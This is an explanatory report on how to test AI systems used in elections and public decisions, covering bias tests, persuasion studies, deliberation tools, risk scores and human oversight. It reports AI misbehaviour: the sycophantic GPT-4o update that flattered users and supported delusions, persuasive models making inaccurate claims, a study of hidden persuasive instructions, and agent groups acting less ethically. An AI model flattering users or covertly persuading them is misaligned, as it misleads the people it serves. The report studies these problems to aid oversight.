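People disagree about what makes an answer neutral, so the choice of test partly determines the result. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for help with one topic from opposing sides. An AI grader judges whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 95, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The grader was one of Anthropic's models, but GPT-5 agreed with its judgments 92 per cent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise reached 85 per cent agreement. Models may agree so often partly because they miss the same things.

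OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests for bias with about 500 questions and penalises five faults, including giving personal opinions, covering only one side and amplifying the user's slant. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any political bias. That figure is low partly because few conversations are political. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. If ChatGPT's users were similar and all the biased answers concerned elections, a rate of 0.01 per cent overall would mean that about 2 per cent of answers on elections were biased.

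*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue while keeping their approval equal. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 on the more liberal side and 0.60 on the more conservative one. Claude, Gemini and Llama also leaned liberal. Grok's averages were almost equal, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

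Stray and colleagues complain that the companies' tests are opaque and leave out human judgments. The first complaint is unfair to Anthropic, which published its questions and grading instructions. Still, the two approaches give noticeably different results. Llama did far worse than GPT on Anthropic's test, but the approval ratings show both models leaning liberal by about the same amount. However, the two comparisons used different versions of GPT.

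Approval is a poor guide when one side has its facts wrong, because that side may dislike a true answer. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values, but most ballot measures also raise factual questions.

Smaller choices in how a test is set up also affect its results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight models a political quiz in 14 languages and many formats, and found that the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all strongly affected a model's apparent political position. *Clash of Languages* (2026) also finds that neutrality varies with the language of the question. The election office should test its chatbot in every language it offers, and publish its definition of neutrality before it sees any scores.

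### How a sycophantic model passed its checks

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how a developer can run many tests and still miss a serious fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

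OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in automated tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new model encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled people's anger, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says users reported that it supported delusions. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI had recognised the problem by 27 April. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

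The user trial was a bad way to look for sycophancy, because people often like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model could score higher. The election office could test for it directly by asking the chatbot whether a tax measure would raise rents, once as a voter who is sure it will and once as a voter who is sure it won't, and checking that both get the same facts.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials look good, giving more weight to testers' impressions, and announcing even subtle updates. It said it might also offer volunteers an early trial phase. These changes should catch another sycophantic model, but they may miss a fault that nobody has thought to measure. Taking testers' vague unease seriously makes OpenAI more likely to catch such a fault.

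### What the persuasion experiments found

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the largest on AI persuasion, with nearly 77,000 responses from British adults. Each person in the treatment group discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared the treatment group's opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

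Conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and more than a third of one model's effect remained a month later. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model increased its persuasive effect by about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points, so an update can change a model's persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power does. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

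The most persuasive instruction was to give people a lot of information, but it often made the information less accurate. The researchers also had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. With open-weights models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 16 points, and that 30 per cent of claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

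False claims do not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may therefore come from models making more claims than they can get right, in which case developers could reduce it.

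*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study of real elections by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. The ballot-measure result should worry an election office more than the presidential one, since voters usually know less about ballot measures than about presidential candidates.

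Changes in people's opinions may not predict what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a conversation with AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The experiments compared only 15 and 8 combinations of models and instructions, so they could have missed a moderate link between changing opinions and getting signatures. Even so, a developer that tests only for changes of opinion could underestimate a model's ability to get people to act.

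### Influence in everyday use

Most of these participants were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do otherwise. Velez and colleagues studied more ordinary use. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned them to different versions for eight weeks. One version had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

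The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation that the researchers gave to another group at the end. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to influence never saw it mentioned. This rarity only partly explains the small effect, because even people who received an argument moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations.

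This is good evidence that a company would struggle to change opinions secretly with an instruction this mild, especially since Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which people should be easy to persuade and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But a company could also train a model to persuade, which they did not test.

The result is less reassuring for the election office. Its users would come to the chatbot to ask about ballot measures, so it would have a chance to influence their reasoning in almost every conversation.

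The office would also find it hard to rule out a small effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the one-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. In a vote with 3 million ballots, one point is 30,000 votes. With the same design, the office would need roughly 37,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point shift.

### When persuasion helps

Persuasive power is also useful for correcting false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. If the office required a chatbot with no persuasive power, the chatbot might be unable to convince a voter that a rumour about the voting deadline was false.

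AI can also help people talk to each other when they disagree. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though neither changed their policy position. Stray and colleagues found that answers giving a paragraph to each side received average approval of 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal side.

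These benefits may shrink outside experiments for the same reason as the harms. Someone who believes in a conspiracy theory may never start a conversation with a chatbot that will dispute it. Distrust can also reduce the benefits. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), a chatbot that tried to correct misconceptions about economics was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

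The office could test for a benefit by giving some voters the chatbot and others the official pamphlet, then asking both groups what the measure would do. If the chatbot's users understood the measure better, the office would have a reason to accept some risk.

### Fewer arguments and less checking

A chatbot can give each person a good answer and still make public debate narrower. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by human writers with essays by five companies' models on 195 questions from *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'.

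The real difference is probably smaller. The newspaper invited the human writers, presumably in part because they disagreed. The researchers also chose one representative argument per model from several essays, which excludes the rarer arguments a model sometimes makes. When they asked for varied essays, between 45 and 82 per cent of each model's arguments were unique, but a typical model still made only about half of the human writers' arguments. The missing ones tended to be narrow and specific. On a question about Americans' obsession with cleanliness, for example, most models did not mention that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

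The evidence about AI's effect on people's own writing is weaker. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use AI. Heavy users were much more likely to write an essay that took no side. But participants chose how much to use the AI, and those with no strong opinion may have relied on it more. The researchers avoided this problem in a test of editing, where they gave models 86 student essays from 2021 along with an expert's comments. The models changed the meaning much more than the students had when revising their own work, and the models' changes tended in the same direction as one another.

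A loss of independent checking is even harder to measure. The election office could plant errors in a trial version, as the grid company could in its simulator, but voters too may be more careful in a trial. A voter who checks answers against the pamphlet this year may stop after three elections without a mistake. Little direct evidence exists on this, and a trial short enough to finish before launch is unlikely to provide it.

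### Why trials miss effects on a whole society

A randomised trial compares people who receive something with people who don't, usually on the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. This assumption is false for public debate. If 100 people in a trial write to newspapers using the argument the chatbot produces most often, hardly anyone will notice. If a million people do, other arguments may get less space, and people who have never used the chatbot will keep reading that argument. A comparison of users with non-users could then find no difference, because the debate had changed for both groups.

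The effect can also build on itself. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that models make their users' writing more alike and that training on AI-generated text makes models' output less varied. These two effects could reinforce each other, so that both users' writing and models' output become less varied over time. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) argues that this loss can be invisible to each user. In its mathematical model, a shared assistant can make each writer easier to understand while reducing variety across the population.

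The effect also depends on which systems other people use. If local newspapers rely on the same model as the election office, a voter who checks one against the other may not discover a mistake. The office cannot learn how likely this is by testing its own chatbot.

Researchers could randomly assign whole counties to have the chatbot or not, which would capture its effects on local conversations. But counties share national media, and many voters everywhere already use other chatbots, so no county would be free of chatbots' influence. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, even the control group used a chatbot for eight weeks, so the trial measured the effect of the hidden instructions, not of chatbots in general.

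### Staged release and audits

The usual substitute for advance testing is to release a system gradually and watch what happens. The election office could start with a few counties and one minor measure. Gradual release works best for faults visible in single conversations, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI recognised within days. It works badly for a slow change in the variety of arguments, which might become noticeable only after the chatbot has spread across the state. Withdrawing a chatbot also does not undo its influence, since part of the change in people's opinions can last at least a month. If the office discovers a slant the week after an election, it is too late to correct the result.

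Outside audits can help detect slant because, as Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Auditors can ask the same questions every day and look for changes. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. That change was obvious without an audit, but regular comparisons could reveal subtler ones. Auditors can also compare rival sources. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had AI models rate the neutrality of articles from both encyclopedias. When the researchers removed their definition of neutrality from the instructions, 86 per cent of a sample of ratings did not change. That makes the ratings look stable, but the models may all apply a similar standard of neutrality that many readers would reject.

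Auditors may miss a slant that appears only in long conversations or when a chatbot remembers a user's earlier remarks. The office could reduce this problem by turning memory off and publishing the chatbot's instructions. It could also let both campaigns question the chatbot every day until the vote. The campaigns would probably find a wrong deadline or a new slant quickly, but they could not tell whether voters had stopped reading the official pamphlet.

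## What can be verified when AI takes part in collective decisions?

The election office's chatbot informs voters, who then decide for themselves. AI can also take part in the decision. Suppose a city council is considering closing a shopping street to cars, and 10,000 residents send comments. An AI system could do any of four jobs for the council, and each requires different evidence.

| Task | What the system does | Main thing to verify |
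|---|---|---|
| Summarising opinions | Reports what the comments say | Accuracy |
| Drafting a group position | Writes statements that residents could endorse | Fair representation |
| Advising officials | Recommends a decision to councillors | Whether councillors decide better with the advice |
| Deciding | Orders the closure | Authority, meaning who gave it the power and who answers for its use |

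A summary is the easiest to check. Staff can read a random sample of 500 comments, list the objections and look for them in the summary. This works for common objections, but if three residents mention a blocked fire exit, the sample has a 14 per cent chance of including any of them. To test whether the summary picks up rare objections, the council could add a few invented comments with unusual objections to a copy of the comments and see whether a trial summary includes them.

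### The Habermas Machine

The best evidence about drafting comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 people in the UK.

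Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election. The members then rank the statements the system offers and criticise the winner, and the system writes revised versions for them to rank.

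The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by giving one member of each of 75 groups that role, along with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have done better. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer than the mediators' and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority.

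The process also brought people closer to agreement. The larger side's lead over the smaller on a question grew by about 8 percentage points on average, but did not change in groups that only read each other's opinions. Human mediators' statements seemed to have a similar effect when they were preferred to the machine's, so the effect may be due more to the procedure than to the AI.

Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight minority opinions had in the statements. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This is good evidence that the machine did not simply side with the majority. However, the measure only places a text on a scale from disagreement to agreement, so a statement could move towards the minority's position and still leave out the minority's main reason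 for holding it.

The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They found some evidence that opinions moved in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. They found no evidence that a slant in the statements caused these shifts, but their test could have missed a modest slant. An undetected slant would be serious in a real assembly, where one system might mediate every group and push them all the same way.

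The machine doesn't check facts, so if all five members of a group wrongly believe that closing the street would block ambulances, their statement may repeat the mistake. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a standard description for such tools, notes that the machine assumes its participants are already informed. Tessler and colleagues recommend using it within a larger process that selects participants carefully. The experiments also led to no binding decisions. In a binding process, residents might learn that strong criticism gives them more weight in the revision, and exaggerate their objections.

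Later work has produced more proposals than trials. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that "common ground" means propositions people accept for the sake of a conversation, without necessarily believing them. So when residents endorse a joint statement, that is not the same as voting for the policy in it. The essay also says that relatively little empirical work has evaluated how well language models support deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) suggests having AI representatives deliberate for people who lack the time. The council would also have to verify that each representative argued as its resident would.

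Some critics think the machine has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Preference ratings cannot resolve this objection, because people may like a statement that ended their argument too early.

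### A mathematical definition of fair representation

When residents are deeply split, a single statement may suit nobody. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) uses a language model to write a short list of statements instead. It also defines a standard, "balanced justified representation", for whether the list represents people in proportion to their numbers.

Suppose n people need a list of k statements. A match assigns each person one statement from the list, dividing the people as evenly as possible among the statements. The match is unfair if, for some level θ, at least n/k people all rate the same other statement at θ or higher while each rates their own statement below θ. A list satisfies the definition if at least one match has no such group.

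In an example with ten residents and a list of two statements, any five residents are a large enough group. The residents rate four possible statements from 0 to 5.

| Statement | Residents 1–5, each | Residents 6–9, each | Resident 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street every day | 5 | 1 | 2 | 31 |
| Close it every day and add a cycle lane | 5 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Close it at weekends only | 3 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
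| Keep it open | 0 | 5 | 3 | 23 |

Choosing the two highest totals would give a list with two versions of the same opinion. That list would be unfair because residents 6 to 10 all rate "keep it open" at 3 or more but rate nothing on the list above 2.

A fairer procedure compares statements by their fifth-highest rating. Both daily closures have a fifth-highest rating of 5, so the procedure picks one of them, say the plain closure, and matches it to residents 1 to 5. Among the five remaining residents, the fifth-highest rating is the lowest one, which is 3 for keeping the street open and 2 for the weekend closure. The procedure therefore adds "keep it open", and the list satisfies the definition.

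This always works. Suppose five people all rate some other statement at 3 or more. When the procedure first matches one of them, all five are still available, so it must choose a statement whose fifth-highest rating is at least 3. The person it matches then rates that statement at least 3, so they cannot belong to a group that is dissatisfied at that level. The same reasoning applies to any other level.

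With a language model, the guarantee depends on the model correctly predicting how people would rate statements they have never seen, and on it finding the best statement for a group among all the statements anyone could write. Suppose the model overestimates support for compromises and predicts that residents 6 to 10 would each give the weekend closure a 4, when their true ratings are 2. The procedure would then choose the closure instead of "keep it open", and the list would be unfair even though the procedure followed every step. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, prove weaker guarantees for models whose answers are only approximately right.

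The council can test the predictions by asking residents to rate the final list. It can't check every possible statement, but it can invite rival ones. If five dissatisfied residents all prefer the same rival by enough, they have shown that their match is unfair. However, the definition doesn't cover a group of four, or residents who never sent a comment. The method also has a practical limit, because the model's instructions get longer with every participant. *Generative Social Choice* shows that this growth is unavoidable without either assumptions about people's preferences or an enormous number of queries.

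### Advice to judges

Courts have used software to advise on individual cases for years, and researchers have publicly tested some of it. COMPAS, a commercial tool older and simpler than a language model, scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and some American judges see its scores. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants.

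The company replied that its labels meant much the same for both groups. Of the defendants labelled higher-risk, 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white ones did reoffend. Both sets of figures are correct, and a formula from Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) explains how:

F = (p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − V)/V) × (1 − M)

In the Florida data, about 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. When reoffending rates differ like this, a risk tool can have higher-risk labels that are correct equally often in both groups and miss the same share of reoffenders in each. But it will then wrongly label a larger share of non-reoffenders as higher-risk in one group than in the other, unless it makes no false alarms at all. A larger test would measure the conflict between these kinds of equality more precisely, but someone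 still has to choose which matters most.

COMPAS was also not very accurate. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that its predictions were right about 65 per cent of the time, while the combined guesses of untrained people recruited online were right 67 per cent of the time.

Even accurate advice may not improve decisions. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw another tool's scores in randomly chosen cases. Early data showed that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, which a court could not have learned by testing only the scores' accuracy.

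### When many agents act at once

Albania has planned an AI assistant for each of 83 members of parliament, according to *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, a note by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The assistants would summarise proceedings that members had missed and suggest responses in debates. Testing one assistant could show how accurate its summaries are, but not how a debate would change if all 83 members received the same suggested response to a bill.

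A small experiment shows how good individual choices can add up to a poor result. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 AI agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers, A and B. Server A recovered from a failure while its status report still listed it as unavailable. In one test, nine agents with unfinished jobs saw a record showing that A was working again. A could complete six jobs and B two, so if a agents chose A and b chose B, the number completed was

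min(a, 6) + min(b, 2)

Seven agents at A and two at B would complete eight jobs. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents had also been told how A could recover, all nine chose A in each of 24 runs, completing six jobs and leaving B idle.

An evaluator testing one agent would probably give it full marks because it acted on the evidence. But if the other eight choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success at A and would certainly succeed at B. All five models in the study left capacity unused after seeing the record. With two of them, giving each agent a different, unexplained number spread the agents out and increased the number of completed jobs, though the overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed. So even knowing how often an agent makes each choice isn't enough to predict how well a group will do.

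The problem also appears when agents can talk to each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, while the single agent achieved 64 per cent. Fewer agents took any action as teams grew. In a simulated clinic, stricter instructions raised the teams' success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3. But the fixes worked only in particular settings, and an institution may not control the agents that people bring to it.

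Groups of AI agents can also behave less ethically than individual agents, as Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. If the council let residents send AI representatives to negotiate over the street, it would have to test the whole negotiation, with a realistic number of representatives and a mixture of models.

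### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and oversee all public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Fortune (2025) reported that parliament approved the cabinet's programme with 82 votes out of 140 while the opposition boycotted.

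Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. It had less formal authority than its ministerial title suggested. A decree made Rama responsible for the virtual ministry, as Kayser-Bril explains in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, and the government had not published details of how the software would work. In February 2026, Shehu wrote in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was still a chatbot, and an IT expert told her there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

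Before making the appointment, the government published no test that could support the promise of incorruptible tenders. The people who run the software can still be bribed. Kayser-Bril points out that they could alter the code or the training data to favour certain bidders, and that an opaque system might hide this better than an official could. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging other tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The investigation continues, and the tenders in question do not include Diella's development.

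Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, found that Albania's procurement law permits AI without clarifying who is accountable for it, and that the country's institutions have significant gaps in their capacity to monitor and audit AI systems.

By November 2026, the plan had become more modest. Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement in which people would continue to make the decisions (Kokonozi, 2026, *Rama*). The government's account, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (Media and Information Agency), quotes him as saying that work on the new electronic system was ready to start. Diella was "being prepared" to help with every stage, including technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. Fourteen months after the appointment, outsiders still had no working procurement system to test.

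A government could make such a promise checkable by publishing the scoring rules before each tender and the scores afterwards, so that losing bidders could recalculate the result. Bidders could then detect a changed score, but not specifications that an official had written to suit one company, which is a common way to rig a tender.

### Who has the right to decide?

Even if Albania eventually shows that Diella chooses better bids than officials do, some people would still object to letting it award contracts. They don't think skill alone gives anyone legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others.

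On one view, legitimacy depends on consent, reasons and accountability. Citizens consent indirectly, by electing the people who decide or who appoint those who do. Without reasons, they can't challenge a decision or judge whether it respects their interests. And someone must answer for mistakes, by losing office if necessary. An AI system can't lose anything it values in the way a minister can, and its stated reasons may leave out what determined its answer. John Danaher adds in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that relying on opaque algorithms can leave people less able to take part in public decisions or understand them.

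Consent is the weakest part of this argument. Hardly anyone has consented to a central bank's choice of interest rate, except in the weak sense that a parliament created the bank. A parliament could delegate a decision to software in the same way and make a minister responsible, as the Albanian decree does. But that responsibility means little if the minister can't find out why the software made a choice or stop it from repeating it.

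The opposing view is that good results can confer legitimacy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally justified if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. That condition doesn't obviously require a human authority. Richard Arneson's *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) defends democracy only to the extent that it produces better results than the alternatives. Diella's speech to parliament, which DW reported, made a similar argument: "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function."

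Supporters of this view can also appeal to public acceptance. The sociologist Max Weber studied legitimacy as a belief among the people who obey, which surveys can measure. But people may accept a system because they know little about it or see no alternative. Even if a survey finds 80 per cent support, whether that gives the system a right to bind the other 20 per cent is a moral question.

The argument from results is strongest where people agree on what a good result is. Nearly everyone wants a road contract to go to a competent company at a fair price, so evidence that a system achieves this is a reason to give it some authority. The residents arguing about the shopping street disagree about what success is. Some want a quieter street and safer crossings, while others want customers to be able to park, and measuring a system's accuracy cannot determine which of these aims matters more.

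Before a system starts work, its supporters also have no record to show that it governs well, only forecasts and perhaps a trial in which officials made the real decisions. An auditor can check some of the other view's requirements, such as whether a law grants the power, whether the institution publishes its reasons and whether a named official can reverse a decision. But the auditor can't determine whether those safeguards are enough to let software close a street against its residents' wishes.

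## What must be checked in the institution that uses the system?

A city can give a named official the power to reverse an AI system's decisions, but that power is of little use if the official has two hundred decisions to review in a morning. Even an accurate system can fail in an institution that isn't ready for it. Suppose the benefits agency's system flags only claims that need a caseworker. If the agency has too few caseworkers to read them, eligible people will wait months for their money, and testing the software alone would not have predicted that delay.

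Staff may also stop using a tool that works. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions about benefit rules. The chatbot made caseworkers more accurate in a randomised trial, but their use of it tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The evaluators concluded that it needed continuing support from the organisations involved.

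### Five kinds of readiness

Legara and colleagues propose five dimensions for checking whether an institution is ready for a particular system. The table applies them to the benefits agency.

| Dimension | Question for the agency | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Who can approve or stop the system, and does it fit the way caseworkers work? | Staff have to enter every claim twice |
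| Data ecosystem maturity | Can the agency obtain records that represent all its claimants? | Farms send paper records that nobody scans |
| Human oversight capacity | Are there enough qualified people to read the flags and overrule them? | Caseworkers confirm flags unread |
| Fiscal sustainability | Is there money for maintenance and new tests after the pilot? | The grant ends and nobody tests the next version |
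| Regulatory alignment readiness | Does the law allow this use of the data, and can claimants challenge the result? | A court stops the scheme after a year |

The dimensions depend on one another. The agency may need legal permission to use tax records before it can find out whether they cover seasonal workers. Legara and colleagues set no pass marks, because some gaps should stop a project while others only justify keeping it to a pilot. They left out public trust and political support, reasoning that a project team can't do much about either before a rollout. Leaving these out keeps the list practical, but distrust can end a project just as a missing budget can.

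### What held back the two school projects

One school visit gave the team enough data to build an early model for the photographic screening tool within two months. Collecting data from more schools then took over six months longer, because the team had to negotiate access at each site and work around the school calendar. About a dozen schools have used the tool. Wider use depends on more varied data, and on data-sharing rules and referral arrangements that are not yet in place.

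The speech project's team abandoned its original plan because the necessary data did not exist. The replacement tool reached a limited pilot. Before any wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with the existing screening method, and a way to avoid stigmatising labels. They also asked for consent procedures and a plan for continuing the project when its leaders changed.

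Two cases can show that such obstacles occur, but not how common they are. Legara and colleagues derived the five dimensions from the same two projects they use to illustrate them and describe no successful rollout for comparison, so nobody can tell whether successful projects had the same gaps. They report no accuracy figures for either tool. One of the obstacles they call institutional, a training set that covered too few kinds of school, is at least partly a fault in the model. They accept that independent teams need to try the framework in other countries and sectors before anyone treats it as a general instrument.

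### Do reviewers catch AI errors?

Of the five dimensions, human oversight is the easiest to test by experiment. European and American rules both require some form of it, and agencies often present it as the remedy for software errors. But people tend to follow a machine's output even when they have evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the benefits agency's work. The researchers asked 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. Most of the caseworkers also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at between 53 and 100 per cent. On questions where the chatbot was sometimes wrong, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 38 per cent of the time, and those who saw a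 wrong suggestion were right about 19 per cent of the time. On the easier questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy.

The chatbot still helped overall, raising the caseworkers' average accuracy from 49 to 70 per cent, but the caseworkers were a poor check on it. When the chatbot was right at least 96 per cent of the time, they were right only 76 per cent of the time, because they rejected so many correct suggestions. They might do better in practice, since the researchers had asked them not to look anything up.

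Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

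Warnings may not help much either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants for jobs or loans. Some received advice from a system that took gender and nationality into account, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They followed that advice as often as other participants followed advice from a system that ignored both.

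People reviewing an AI system's output catch some kinds of error far more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82 per cent of errors such as confused digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table, but only 31 per cent of figures that broke one of the rules for what to count. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

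Some experiments find much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Participants had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, which may have made them less suggestible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out conditions for effective review of AI-written software, recommends the same order. But a caseworker who decides each claim before looking at the system's answer saves hardly any time.

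Redesigning the reviewers' screen is cheaper, but it can make them overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues built a display that listed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. Reviewers who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### When a reviewer is only a formality

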